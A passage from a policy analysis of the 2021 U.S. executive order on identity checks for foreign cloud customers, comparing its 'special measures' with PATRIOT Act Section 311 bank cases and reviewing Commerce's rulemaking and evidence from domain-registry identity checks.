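Jon DiMaggio, chief security strategist at the threat-analysis firm Analyst1, called the order a "much-needed step" in Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021). His other remarks in the article were about which technology the government should allow into critical systems, so they offer little support for identity checks. The Chamber of Commerce wrote to the White House budget office on 27 January to back the order's goal, but by October it wanted Biden to rescind the order.

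Daniel also approved of the goal but doubted the method. He told SC Media that hackers often break into existing cloud accounts instead of opening their own, and that they can open new ones with stolen identities. A stolen name and card number would not get past a provider that also compared the customer's face with a passport photograph, but even checks this strict would not stop hackers from breaking into existing accounts. Daniel also worried that a badly designed rule could weaken American companies' dominance of the cloud market. Others feared a conflict with European standards while the United States and Europe were negotiating over data transfers.

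Elizabeth Wharton of the security firm Scythe expected the rule to hurt small providers most, because a two-person company can't handle compliance the way Google can. She thought such companies might pay Google or Apple to verify customers for them. She also suggested that the rule might work better against streaming sites that infringe copyright, which Trump had not written it to target, than against hackers with stolen accounts.

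Mike Maney, a spokesman for the cloud provider Linode, argued that the order was redundant if it was meant to keep embargoed countries off American servers, and would fail on statutory and constitutional grounds if it was meant to create a new kind of embargo. He thought companies like Linode would probably not have to do anything in either case. His argument addressed the order's power to ban customers but not its identity checks, which would have applied to Linode's ordinary customers in countries under no embargo.

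Many people were unsure whether the order would survive the month. Alex Stamos, a Stanford professor who was helping SolarWinds recover from the attack, thought Biden might add a comment period or "wholesale wipe out every executive order". Trump's order already required one. Biden paused pending regulations across the government on 20 January but did not revoke the order.

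## Barring countries and persons: special measures and their model in banking law

Section 2 of the 2021 order would let the Commerce Department make American cloud providers turn away particular foreign customers, or all customers in a particular country. Much of its wording matches Section 311 of the PATRIOT Act, a banking law that the Treasury has used to cut foreign banks off from the dollar. Commerce has never used this power, so the Treasury's cases are the best available guide to how it might work.

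### How Section 311 works

Section 311 comes from the same act as the rule on identifying bank customers. Under 31 U.S.C. § 5318A, the Treasury can act when "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that a foreign country, a foreign financial institution, a class of international transactions or a type of account is "of primary money laundering concern". This is a low standard, and the Treasury doesn't have to charge anyone with a crime or persuade a judge first. It must consult the secretary of state and the attorney general, and weigh factors such as how much money laundering goes through a bank and how much legitimate business it does.

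The Treasury can then choose one or more of five special measures. In practice FinCEN, its financial crimes bureau, makes the choice.

| Special measure | What American banks must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep records of transactions linked to the target, or report them |
| 2 | Find out who really owns certain accounts that foreigners hold in the United States |
| 3 | Identify the customers of a foreign bank who use its "payable-through" account, which they can draw on directly |
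| 4 | Identify the customers whose payments pass through a foreign bank's correspondent account |
| 5 | Refuse, close or restrict either kind of account |

The Treasury can impose the first four measures by order, which lapses after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it. The fifth always requires a regulation. Before choosing a measure, the Treasury must consider whether other countries have acted, what the measure would cost American banks, and how it would affect legitimate business, the payment system, national security and foreign policy.

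### Why a bank needs a correspondent account

A correspondent account is an account that one bank holds at another to make and receive payments. Suppose a shoe importer in Cyprus owes $50,000 to a factory in Vietnam. The importer's bank has no account at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so it can't settle a large dollar payment by itself. It asks the New York bank where it keeps its dollars to pay the factory's bank, which probably has a dollar account in New York too. Most large international payments in dollars pass through the United States this way, even when neither customer is American.

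A small bank with no account in New York may use one that belongs to a larger foreign bank, an arrangement called nesting. A bank that loses all its correspondents can no longer handle dollars for its customers, who may take their business elsewhere. Other foreign banks may drop it for fear of losing their own accounts in New York. The fifth measure binds only American banks, but it can ruin a bank in a country where American regulators have no authority.

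### Banco Delta Asia

On 20 September 2005, FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau with about $35 million in equity. FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) accused the bank of serving North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than 20 years. The most serious accusation, attributed only to "sources", was that senior bank officials accepted counterfeit American currency from North Koreans and agreed to put it into circulation. FinCEN made the measure final in March 2007.

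It took the bank more than 13 years to get the ban lifted. It petitioned FinCEN in April 2007 and was refused that September. It petitioned again in November 2010, and FinCEN took almost nine years to refuse a second time, according to FinCEN's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia (BDA)* (2020). In the meantime the bank sued and arranged two independent reviews of its controls. FinCEN finally repealed the ban in August 2020 to settle the lawsuit, less than a year after concluding that those controls were still inadequate. It also withdrew the 2005 finding and agreed to reassess the bank. If FinCEN proposes another ban, it must let the bank see and comment on the unclassified evidence.

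### FBME Bank

FBME Bank had a Tanzanian charter but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014, FinCEN linked it to at least 4,500 suspicious transfers, totaling at least $875 million, through American correspondent accounts. FinCEN also alleged that one customer was a front company for a Syrian weapons research center and that another had received money from a financier of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group.

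FinCEN had only proposed a ban, but American banks closed FBME's accounts, and banks elsewhere suspended its dollar accounts. The Bank of Tanzania's *Public Notice* (2017) records that the central bank took over FBME's management on 24 July 2014, nine days after the finding. Cyprus's central bank took over FBME's Cypriot branch. FinCEN did not issue the final ban until July 2015, when, by FBME's account, about $800 million of its money was frozen.

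FBME sued, and on 27 August 2015, a day before the ban was due to take effect, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked it. In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2015), he accepted that FinCEN could rely on classified evidence, which Congress lets the Treasury show to the judge alone. FinCEN could also withhold other banks' confidential reports of suspicious activity, since it had summarized them. But it had withheld unclassified material too, including news articles and a blog post, and Cooper thought the secrecy of the other evidence made it more important to disclose this material. FinCEN had also failed to explain why conditions on FBME's accounts would not be enough.

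The government argued that blocking the ban would not help FBME, because banks had already stopped doing business with it. Cooper took this as a reason to grant the injunction, since a bank without dollar accounts posed little danger while the case went on.

FinCEN reissued the ban in March 2016. That September, Cooper rejected FBME's constitutional due process claims but found that FinCEN had not properly answered the bank's objections to how the agency used the suspicious activity reports. FBME had complained, for example, that FinCEN looked at the total volume of suspicious transactions rather than their share of the bank's business. FinCEN replied that judging by share would let a large bank move large criminal sums unnoticed. Cooper accepted this and FinCEN's other answers, and upheld the ban on 14 April 2017.

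The case also shows how little the target of secret evidence can find out. FBME accused FinCEN of leaving a Cypriot audit report out of the official record. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Mnuchin* (2017), the government answered with a classified statement that only the judge could read. So FBME could not learn from it whether the report was in the record.

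The lawsuit had forced FinCEN to disclose more and explain itself better. But three weeks after Cooper's final ruling, the Bank of Tanzania revoked FBME's license and announced its liquidation, citing the ruling.

Banca Privada d'Andorra, like FBME, suffered before a ban was final. FinCEN proposed the ban in March 2015, and the Andorran government took control of the bank and planned its liquidation before FinCEN issued a final rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *DC Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Challenge to FinCEN Section 311 Finding*. Two of the majority shareholders sued, but the courts dismissed their case. Section 311 gives a foreign bank a chance to comment before the fifth measure takes effect, but this helps little if the bank's partners act before hearing its response.

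### Huione Group

Huione Group is a Cambodian conglomerate that ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace where merchants sold money laundering services and equipment for scams. On 5 May 2025 FinCEN proposed to ban it, and on 16 October it issued the final rule, which took effect a month later. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) found that the group received at least $4 billion in illicit funds between August 2021 and January 2025. FinCEN relied partly on evidence it did not publish. The sums it publicly tied to North Korean hackers and online scams total less than a tenth of the $4 billion.

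Only one part of the group, Huione Pay, responded to the proposal. FinCEN gave it 44 days to comment and refused to extend the deadline. Huione Pay claimed to be independent of the rest of the group but offered no proof, although a legitimate company should be able to document its ownership in far less than 44 days.

FinCEN considered and rejected the lighter measures. It reasoned that Huione could hide the real parties to a transaction behind shell companies, so banks that kept better records would mostly collect the shell companies' names. Huione also had no direct account at an American bank and got its dollars through nested accounts abroad. The rule therefore requires American banks to warn any foreign bank they believe is serving Huione that it could lose its own account with them.

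Before the first rule was final, a commenter asked FinCEN to cover any company that took over Huione's business under a new name. FinCEN thought this unnecessary. By November 2025, signs for a company called H-Pay had replaced Huione Pay's at its headquarters and several branches, and callers to a Huione hotline were being told to use H-Pay's app. By December, H-Pay's customers had made a run on it. In June 2026, eight months after the first rule was final, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed to add H-Pay and "any successor entity" to the ban.

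### Section 2 of the order beside the statute

Both texts call their restrictions "special measures", and they share a good deal of other language.

| Subject | Section 311 | The 2021 order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" | The same words |
| Judging a country | "whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty" | The same words |
| Judging a bank or person | How far it serves "legitimate business purposes in the jurisdiction" | The same words |
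| Cost to American companies | "a significant competitive disadvantage" for financial institutions | The same words, for cloud providers |
| The ban itself | "prohibit, or impose conditions upon, the opening or maintaining" of certain bank accounts | "prohibit or impose conditions on the opening or maintaining" of cloud accounts |

Trump did not cite Section 311 in the order. In 2021, the Department of Commerce asked whether there were "examples or frameworks" it should draw on when choosing a measure, but didn't suggest Section 311. When it introduced the 2024 proposed rule, it wrote that it had looked at a variety of sources for special measures, but named only the procedure of the Treasury's sanctions office, which is separate from FinCEN. The link to Section 311 is therefore an inference from the wording, though so many matching phrases are hard to explain as coincidence.

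The order adapts the banking test to servers. Commerce can act against a country if "any significant number" of foreign persons there resell American servers that hackers use, or rent American servers for hacking themselves. The test sets no minimum share, so a country with a large and mostly honest hosting industry could meet it. Commerce must also consider how much hacking comes from the country and how much its authorities have helped American investigators. Those factors count against a country like the sub-reseller's in the Dallas example, where the government had no duty to answer the FBI.

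Commerce can act against a particular person only if it has reasonable grounds to find a "pattern of conduct". For someone who rents servers directly, the pattern is obtaining them for use in hacking. For a reseller, it is offering servers that hackers use, whether or not the reseller knows about the hacking. Commerce must weigh the reseller's legitimate business and consider whether a step short of a special measure would be enough. It must also consult six other senior officials, including the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury.

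The main difference is in the measures available. The measures in Section 311 range from record-keeping to closing accounts, while the order gives Commerce only two, one for customers in a country and one for particular persons. Each lets Commerce prohibit accounts or set conditions on them. Trump may have seen no need for separate record-keeping measures because section 1 of the order already calls for records on every foreign customer. Commerce could also use conditions instead of a ban, for example by letting a suspect reseller keep its account as long as it verified its own customers.

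The country measure has a drafting gap. Commerce can make a finding against a country because many people there rent servers directly for hacking, but the measure itself mentions only countries where people offer servers to others. On a literal reading, Commerce could make such a finding and still have no power to restrict accounts there unless the country also had enough resellers.

### Servers compared with dollars

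The comparison with banking works best for intermediaries such as foreign resellers. US officials can't give orders to a hosting company in Moldova, just as they can't to a bank in Macau, but they can give orders to the American companies that supply it. A few of those companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the world's cloud capacity. A foreign reseller that sells only American servers would be in serious trouble if all of them had to stop serving it. A coordinated ban would also make it harder for sellers like MaxiDed's merchants to switch from one American supplier to another.

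The comparison is much weaker for hackers. A bank without access to New York has no good substitute, because large dollar payments have to settle somewhere that holds dollars. A hacker who loses a server in Virginia can rent one in Germany within minutes, often cheaply, and run the same software on it. The hacker mainly loses the disguise of an American address, which was valuable in the SolarWinds attack but matters less for controlling a botnet or storing stolen files. Some companies also warned Commerce that the threat of special measures would drive honest foreign customers to foreign clouds.

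FBME's correspondent banks abroad also had a strong reason to drop it, because they needed their own accounts in New York. A German hosting company that owns its servers has much less to fear from Commerce and could keep serving a reseller that American providers had to refuse.

A new name also makes it easier to evade a ban on renting servers than a ban on banking. Huione's replacement company needed a Cambodian payment license, premises and customers willing to trust it with their money. A barred MaxiDed merchant buying servers at retail would have needed little more than another name and a way to pay. A ban on a named person therefore works only if providers can recognize that person when they apply again under a different name.

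### The 180-day lock

Under section 2(e) of the order, Commerce cannot require any special measure until 180 days after it issues final identification rules under section 1. Commerce proposed identification rules in January 2024 but has not made them final, so it cannot yet use this power.

Trump gave no reason for the 180-day delay in the order, but a sensible reason would be that it would have given providers time to collect and check information about where their customers are. A provider needs this information to refuse all customers in a certain country. Commerce asked companies in 2021 what tools they had for determining location. IP addresses and billing addresses are poor evidence because hackers can fake or disguise both. However, the delay also prevents Commerce from acting against a notorious reseller whose name and address are already well known.

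The restriction exists only in an executive order, so a president could remove it by signing another one. In the meantime the government can use sanctions, as it did against Funnull. For a reseller that knowingly serves criminals, sanctions do everything a special measure would and more. Special measures would be more useful than sanctions mainly where the government wanted to restrict a whole country's accounts, set conditions on accounts, or act against a careless reseller without freezing all its American property.

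### The procedure Commerce proposed in 2024

Under the 2024 proposed rule, a case would begin with a referral to Commerce. Commerce would then investigate whether it had reasonable grounds to act against the country or person. If it decided it did, it would publish its finding, and the special measure would take effect 30 days later.

The public part of this process would be much faster than FinCEN's procedure for closing accounts. The ban on Huione took effect more than six months after FinCEN proposed it. Thirty days is a reasonable time for an honest customer of a barred reseller to move a website to another company, but a hacker can move in an afternoon.

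The target's chance to respond could depend on the legal form of the finding. FBME won its injunction under the law on making regulations, which gave it a right to see the unclassified evidence and comment on it before the ban took effect. Section 311 requires a regulation for each such ban. The 2021 order requires regulations to set up the system but doesn't clearly require a new one for each country or person. Commerce asked in 2021 whether it should publish its findings as orders, as regulations or in another form. A foreign reseller named in an order might have to go to court before it saw any evidence. Even in court, it might not see all the evidence, because IEEPA, like Section 311, lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone.

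## Commerce's slow rulemaking, 2021 to 2023

Biden quickly reversed many of the orders that Trump issued shortly before leaving office. He kept this one after several large cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). The Commerce Department therefore still had to propose its identity rules by 18 July 2021, but it had published nothing by then. On 6 August it sent the White House an advance notice asking for public comments. It published the proposed rule on 29 January 2024, 925 days late.

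| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce prepares the advance notice | 19 January to 6 August 2021 | 199 |
| The White House reviews it | 6 August to 13 September 2021 | 38 |
| Commerce publishes it (24 September) and takes comments | 13 September to 25 October 2021 | 42 |
| Commerce drafts the proposed rule | 25 October 2021 to 16 August 2023 | 660 |
| The White House reviews the draft | 16 August 2023 to 19 January 2024 | 156 |
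| Commerce publishes the proposed rule | 19 to 29 January 2024 | 10 |

The review dates come from Patrick Coyle, a blogger who follows announcements from the White House office that reviews regulations. Coyle (2021), in *DOC Publishes IaaS Cybersecurity ANPRM*, dated the first review. A later post on his blog, Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM* (2024), misprints the start of the second review as August 2024, seven months after Commerce published the proposed rule. On 17 August 2023, Coyle had reported the draft's arrival, a day after the office announced it. Official documents are also consistent with 2023. A White House plan from that July scheduled the proposal for the summer, and the proposed rule's docket number begins with 240119, apparently the date of approval.

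When Biden signed the AI order on 30 October 2023, the White House had already been reviewing Commerce's draft rule on identity checks for 75 days. Commerce had therefore written the draft before anyone told it to cover AI training.

### The questions of September 2021

The Department of Commerce asked 15 numbered questions, many of them in several parts, and gave the public 31 days to answer.

One of the hardest questions was whether a provider could verify foreign customers without verifying everyone, or at least keep the effect on Americans small. Commerce also wanted to know whether providers had information on the true users behind their resellers.

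Several questions concerned exemptions, which Trump's order allowed for providers that followed good security practices. Commerce asked which industry standards it should use to judge a provider, whether the provider could assess itself or would need an outside auditor, and whether an exemption should expire. It also suggested a partial exemption, under which a provider could skip the checks at sign-up but would still have to monitor its customers afterward.

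Commerce asked how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's consumer privacy law would affect the records that providers would have to keep, and whether to limit how long providers could keep them. To enforce the rules, it said it could check a provider's compliance only after tracing an attack to that provider's servers, audit providers periodically, or have them report suspicious accounts, as banks do.

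Commerce acknowledged the main weakness of identity checks, which is that foreign hackers can often get fake names and government documents. It asked whether it should therefore put more weight on monitoring customers than on checking them at the start, and whether banks or other industries had better ways of spotting false papers.

In another question in 2021, Commerce described the Treasury's customer due diligence and Section 311 regulations as "similar regulatory frameworks" and asked how the cloud industry differed from the industries they covered. This comparison, along with the matching phrases, supports the link between the order's special measures and Section 311.

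### The comments and Commerce's replies

The Department of Commerce received only 21 comments. In its 2024 proposed rule, it wrote that commenters "generally supported" making providers verify all prospective customers. That is hard to reconcile with the industry's comments. Microsoft and Google Cloud asked the department to walk back the proposal, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*. Two other commenters, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wanted Biden to rescind the order. Both agreed with the order's goal, which Commerce may have counted as support, but the department did not publish a tally of commenters' positions.

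The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argued in its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* that providers left alone will check customers less than society would want, because they earn money from anonymous accounts while other people bear much of the cost if a customer turns out to be a hacker. The group accepted that a rule might affect American customers but did not think this was a reason to give up on it. It also suggested that the government consider duties to identify business customers that would extend well beyond foreigners renting servers.

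But the same group wanted a fairly light rule. Since nearly all customers obey the law, it saw the task as finding outliers. It proposed a minimal check at sign-up, followed by a continuing duty to verify the customer again, and opposed requiring any particular technology. Other commenters asked Commerce to cover as many products as possible, so that hackers could not avoid the rule by choosing a different service.

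ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* makes the fullest case against customer identification, with four objections. First, a provider can't separate foreign customers from American ones unless the Americans prove their identity too. Second, few people have an electronic ID that a company can check online, so staff would have to examine papers from all over the world, in many languages, without meeting the customer. Third, customers would be sending scans of sensitive documents, which would give hackers a new reason to break into cloud companies. Fourth, the people the government most wants to find are the most likely to cheat, for example by using shell companies or buying verified accounts from criminals.

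The second point is a little overstated, since banks can check some remote customers against databases instead of documents. ITIF also conceded that better records on business customers could help legal action against spammers and malware distributors. It preferred voluntary cooperation, including an industry plan for verifying customers and research into whether the proposed rules would work.

Commerce responded to the first point by proposing in 2024 that providers collect basic details from all prospective customers but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. A hacker in Moscow who claimed to live in Ohio would have to supply a name, address, telephone number and payment details consistent with the claim, and the provider would have to decide whether to believe them. Commerce seems to have been unsure that this would work, because it asked for comments on whether the details would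 be enough to tell foreigners from Americans.

The proposal thus brought back part of Trump's December 2020 draft, which had also covered American customers.

Commerce was more definite about shell companies. Providers would have to identify the beneficial owners of any customer that is a company. Commerce defined beneficial owners as the individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it.

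**The case for a risk-based approach.** Microsoft and Google Cloud argued that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims (Friedman, 2021). The same article quoted BSA, a software trade association, which doubted that the benefits of the rules would "outweigh their costs". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, described in *EO 13984, Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (2021) how providers watch for unusual behavior and remove illicit accounts. It admitted that the industry had yet to agree on best practices. Other commenters wanted room to adjust their checks as hackers changed their methods.

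These companies had an obvious interest in a rule that let them keep their existing practices. There is still a practical case for flexibility, because a company that rents whole data centers to a few corporations faces different risks from one that sells five-dollar servers to strangers.

Commerce largely adopted this approach. Its proposal would require every provider to collect a short list of details but let each design its own checks around its products and customers, subject to the banks' "reasonable belief" standard. Providers would have to give the department a written description of their program on request. They would probably have had a year to comply after a final rule.

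The Chamber was especially worried about national identification numbers. It pointed out that providers had no good worldwide system for verifying them online, and that hackers would probably supply false ones. Commerce agreed that verifying the numbers would be too burdensome and was unnecessary for establishing identity, so it left them out of the proposal. This was a real concession, because Trump's order had listed them, though the order's warning against undue burdens gave the department some justification.

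**Domain names and privacy.** Many commenters wanted the rule to help investigators get the domain registration data that registrars had hidden because of the GDPR, a goal that Trump's order doesn't mention. Commerce declined, excluding domain registration from its definition of IaaS because a registrar sells a name and supplies no processing, storage or network capacity. The definition did include content delivery networks, proxy services and the service that translates domain names into internet addresses.

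Other commenters wanted assurance that a provider could follow the rule without breaking the GDPR. Commerce replied that either the GDPR did not protect the requested information or an exemption would apply. The first claim is doubtful, since the GDPR protects an individual's name and home address. An exemption may apply, but Commerce did not say which one.

**Foreign customers who might leave.** ITIF warned that sign-up delays and privacy worries would drive honest foreign customers to foreign clouds. The Chamber was most concerned about Europe, where governments were already backing projects and security standards that could shut out American providers. Both also feared that a new American rule on foreigners' identity documents would complicate negotiations with the EU over personal data. The two sides were working on a replacement for Privacy Shield, an arrangement that companies had used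 to send Europeans' data to the United States until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2020.

None of the companies whose comments are described here said how many customers they expected to lose, at least in the widely known parts of those comments. Commerce accepted that some providers would face compliance costs and promised to keep the cost of special measures down. It also agreed with commenters that the order did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. That may have helped more than anything else with Europe, since it settled that the rule would not apply to customers of an Irish subsidiary.

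Many commenters hoped that Commerce would publish a list of good practices and exempt anyone who followed it. Others thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of the order. Commerce proposed letting a provider apply in writing for an exemption for itself, a type of account or a foreign reseller. The application would describe the provider's program for preventing abuse. But more than two years after first raising the subject, the department was still asking the public which practices should qualify.

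### The revival in 2023

The public saw little sign of the rule for more than a year after the comment period closed. When the White House commissioned NSTAC's study in December 2022, it also asked the committee to look into progress on Trump's order.

Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, committed the administration to carrying out the order as part of a "risk-based approach" to cloud security. On 13 July the White House released the *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, which listed the task as item 2.4.1 and gave Commerce until 30 September 2023, the end of the fiscal year, to publish a proposed rule. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to help.

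The plan describes a rule with requirements for providers and resellers, and a way to decide which precautions would qualify for an exemption. So exemptions had become a large part of the project before Commerce finished its draft. The department sent that draft to the White House 34 days after the plan came out. Commerce could meet the deadline only if the review went unusually fast, and it missed the deadline by four months.

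On 26 September, while the review was under way, NSTAC voted unanimously to approve its report, which found that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse. Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom put this more mildly at the vote, telling members that such requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse, according to NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). Tan led the study with Stephen Schmidt of Amazon, which would have had to carry out the checks.

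That word makes a considerable difference because the committee also found that no single measure would solve the problem. A finding that identity checks would fail on their own therefore does not distinguish them from the other measures the committee considered. The written finding, in the draft members had before them, has no such qualification.

Some government officials had told NSTAC that identity rules would standardize the data that providers collect and make threats easier to monitor. At least one official was more skeptical, and admitted having no data on whether a requirement would be useful. Some people from the financial industry thought even their own identity checks were of limited use. Others pointed out that people expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account.

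Much of the criticism concerned side effects. More demand for false identities could enlarge the market for stolen ones. People living under authoritarian governments might avoid American servers for fear that their own police would learn of the records. Europeans might see the rule as a new surveillance program, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei might win the customers who left, especially in developing countries. One company said it had already lost business in a country that imposed similar requirements, because customers didn't want to hand over the extra information. This is an actual experience and deserves more weight than the forecasts, though the committee named neither the company nor the country and gave no figures. (Whether hackers would simply evade the checks is a separate question, with evidence of its own.)

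Unlike the Chamber and ITIF, the committee did not recommend rescinding the order. It saw the identity rule as a possible incentive for providers to adopt good practices, since those that didn't would have to start verifying customers' identities. Under that plan, the threat of the rule would be useful even if the checks caught few hackers.

The committee also advised against copying the banks' system of suspicious activity reports without further study. Nobody had been able to tell it what a cloud provider should consider suspicious enough to report. Commerce still asked in the 2024 proposal whether providers should report warning signs to the government.

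The advice came too late to affect the first draft, which Commerce had sent to the White House 41 days before the vote, but it could still have influenced changes during the review. Commerce did not wait for the agreed list of good practices the committee wanted. The proposal it published in January 2024 would have required providers to collect identity data from the start unless they obtained an exemption.

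### Why it took so long

Some of the delay is clearly explained in the record. Trump left the work to an incoming administration, which spent more than six months preparing an advance notice that the order did not require. Preparing the notice was enough to make the July 2021 deadline impossible to meet. The second White House review then lasted 156 days, well beyond the usual 90.

Commerce had the draft for 660 of the 1,105 days between Trump's order and the proposed rule. This was the longest gap in the process and the least explained. In its account of the rule's history, the department goes straight from the 21 comments it received in 2021 to the proposal, though those comments can't have taken long to read.

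Responsibility for the rule moved to another office within Commerce during this time. A deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security signed the advance notice in 2021, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, issued the proposal in 2024. New staff would have needed time to learn the subject, but neither document gives the date of the transfer or connects it with the delay. The rule was also missing from the government's spring 2023 list of planned regulations, only months before Commerce sent the draft for review. This suggests that the schedule was unsettled until late, or that the list was out of date.

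Large companies and their lobbyists opposed the rule and won changes to its contents, but there is no public evidence that they also slowed it down. The department sent its draft to the White House while NSTAC was still working on its report, which suggests that the department was not looking for a reason to wait.

The talks with Europe may also have delayed the rule. Commenters had asked Commerce not to disturb them, and the draft went to the White House in August 2023, a month after the European Commission approved the new data arrangement. But the White House plan from that July, which gave Commerce a deadline, explains the timing equally well, and no official seems to have publicly linked the rule to the talks.

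The subject was also difficult, as the 2021 questions show, but that does not fully explain the delay, because Commerce did not use the time to settle those questions. In January 2024 it was still asking how to tell foreigners from Americans, whether to require audits and what should count as good practice.

The AI order can explain only the last part of the delay. It came more than two years after the original deadline, when the draft was already under review. Commerce then had to add new provisions on AI training and foreign resellers, and the White House took another 81 days to approve the result. The government's fall 2023 list of planned regulations still described a rule that carried out only the 2021 order.

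## Does checking customers' identity reduce abuse of servers?

Identity checks could deter hackers from renting servers, help investigators find those who rent anyway, or merely send hackers to a different provider, and each effect needs separate evidence.

If identity checks deter hackers, a provider that makes them should see less abuse than a similar provider that doesn't. A large provider could test this most cleanly by verifying a random half of its new customers and comparing the abuse complaints about each half. Complaint counts don't measure whether the checks help investigators, so researchers would also need case files showing how often and how quickly subpoenas led to the actual hacker before and after the checks began. They would also have to count abuse at other providers, because a provider's complaints would fall even if its hackers had only moved to a competitor.

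Nobody appears to have published a trial of identity checks on cloud hosting. In 2026 Bijmans and colleagues called research on the effectiveness of particular anti-abuse measures "remarkably limited". The nearest evidence comes from domain names and SIM cards.

### Chinese domain names and the move to .ru

For much of 2007 and 2008, a domain name ending in .cn, the Chinese country code, cost one yuan (10 to 15 US cents) and required little paperwork. Spammers bought these names in bulk because they needed new ones whenever the old ones were blacklisted. On 14 December 2009 the Chinese registry, CNNIC, began requiring paper documents and checking them. It also limited registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to about 69 yuan, or $10.

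Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) tracked how spammers responded in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*. They collected domains from three spam feeds and a popular blacklist between November 2009 and March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. Spammers' new .cn registrations nearly disappeared within days of the announcement. Their registrations under .ru, the Russian ending, surged immediately afterward and by mid-January had reached the old .cn volume. The spam itself did not change until about six weeks after the new rules began, apparently because spammers were using up a stock of .cn names. The total volume of spam did not fall.

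This is the clearest evidence of displacement, but the price rose at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the drop to price. They also noticed that a large part of the drop came before the announcement, and suspected that some spammers had inside knowledge.

Russia soon began requiring identification too. From 1 April 2010, applicants for .ru names had to supply a copy of a passport or legal registration papers, according to Krebs on Security (2010). The security company M86 later found that .ru names made up a third of all the unique domains it saw in spam in one month, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. The Russian requirement evidently did not drive spammers out as the Chinese changes had.

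China also lost many customers. CENTR's *Evolution of .CN registrations* records that the total fell below four million, and describes the lost names as mainly illicit. That is somewhat doubtful, since a price rise from one yuan to 69 would also have put off speculators and honest people with little money. Registrations recovered gradually from 2011, helped by a change that let individuals register with personal identity documents.

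Liu and colleagues also studied a registrar that acted alone. In September 2010 eNom, one of the largest registrars, agreed to work with a monitoring group to identify illegal online pharmacies among its customers. By late January it had suspended 825 of the 1,223 eNom pharmacy domains in the researchers' spam data. The suspensions cost the spammers money, but eNom had registered only 9% of the pharmacy domains in that data. Over three days in October, 100 of its pharmacy domains moved to a single rival registrar.

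### Fake shops under .dk

Identity checks had better results in Denmark. In November 2017, an analysis for DIFO, the foundation responsible for the .dk ending, identified 3,075 web shops as probable scams, or 6.73% of all active .dk shops. Many sold counterfeit goods. DIFO's subsidiary, DK Hostmaster, then tightened its identity checks. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03%, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. After DK Hostmaster tightened the checks further for foreign customers, only about 50 remained, or 0.12% (DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*).

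Danish customers had to identify themselves with NemID, the national digital identity. Foreign customers had no equivalent, so the registry gave each of them a risk score, as DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) describes. A customer with no sign of risk got the domain at once. A low-risk customer could use it but had to prove their identity within 30 days, and a high-risk customer had to prove it before the domain would work. To score customers, the registry used spam data and what it had learned from more than 2,000 earlier seizures.

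The registry removed 3,816 domains because their owners failed to document who they were. Most of these owners seem not to have sent any documents, since DIFO mentions only four whose documents it rejected. The scammers could perhaps have forged documents, but may not have thought a throwaway shop was worth the effort.

The checks also gave the registry a simpler way to take down fake shops' domains. DIFO does not regulate website content, and the police had to investigate and get a court order to seize a domain over counterfeit goods. The registry could demand proof of identity on its own authority and delete the domain if the registrant provided none, without having to show that the shop was fake.

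Police seizures continued during this period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the checks. DIFO also had an interest in a good result. Its figures cover only .dk, and the shops may have reopened under .com, where Danes could still buy from them.

Abuse has stayed low, however. In 2025 the registry, now called Punktum dk, suspended 12 of about 1.3 million domains after complaints, nine of them for false contact details, according to its *Rapport om sikkerhed på .dk* (2026) and accompanying figures. Of the 3,578 domains that Danish courts had ordered telecom companies to block, seven ended in .dk and 1,009 in .com (Punktum dk). The registry also contacted 953 domain owners about suspected abuse, though some of them may have been hacked.

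### The registrars that phishers choose

Phishing websites imitate real ones to steal passwords and other personal information. In *INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study first released in 2024, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) examined why phishers prefer some registrars to others. From phishing addresses reported between August 2023 and January 2024, they selected 14,474 domains, at 31 registrars, that criminals had apparently registered for phishing. They also tried to open accounts at the registrars. Of the 31, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six tested whether a phone number worked.

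The researchers then compared 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending. They used a statistical model to estimate how the number of phishing domains varies with each feature when the others stay constant.

| Feature | Associated difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Customers' software can open accounts or register domains automatically | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
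| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
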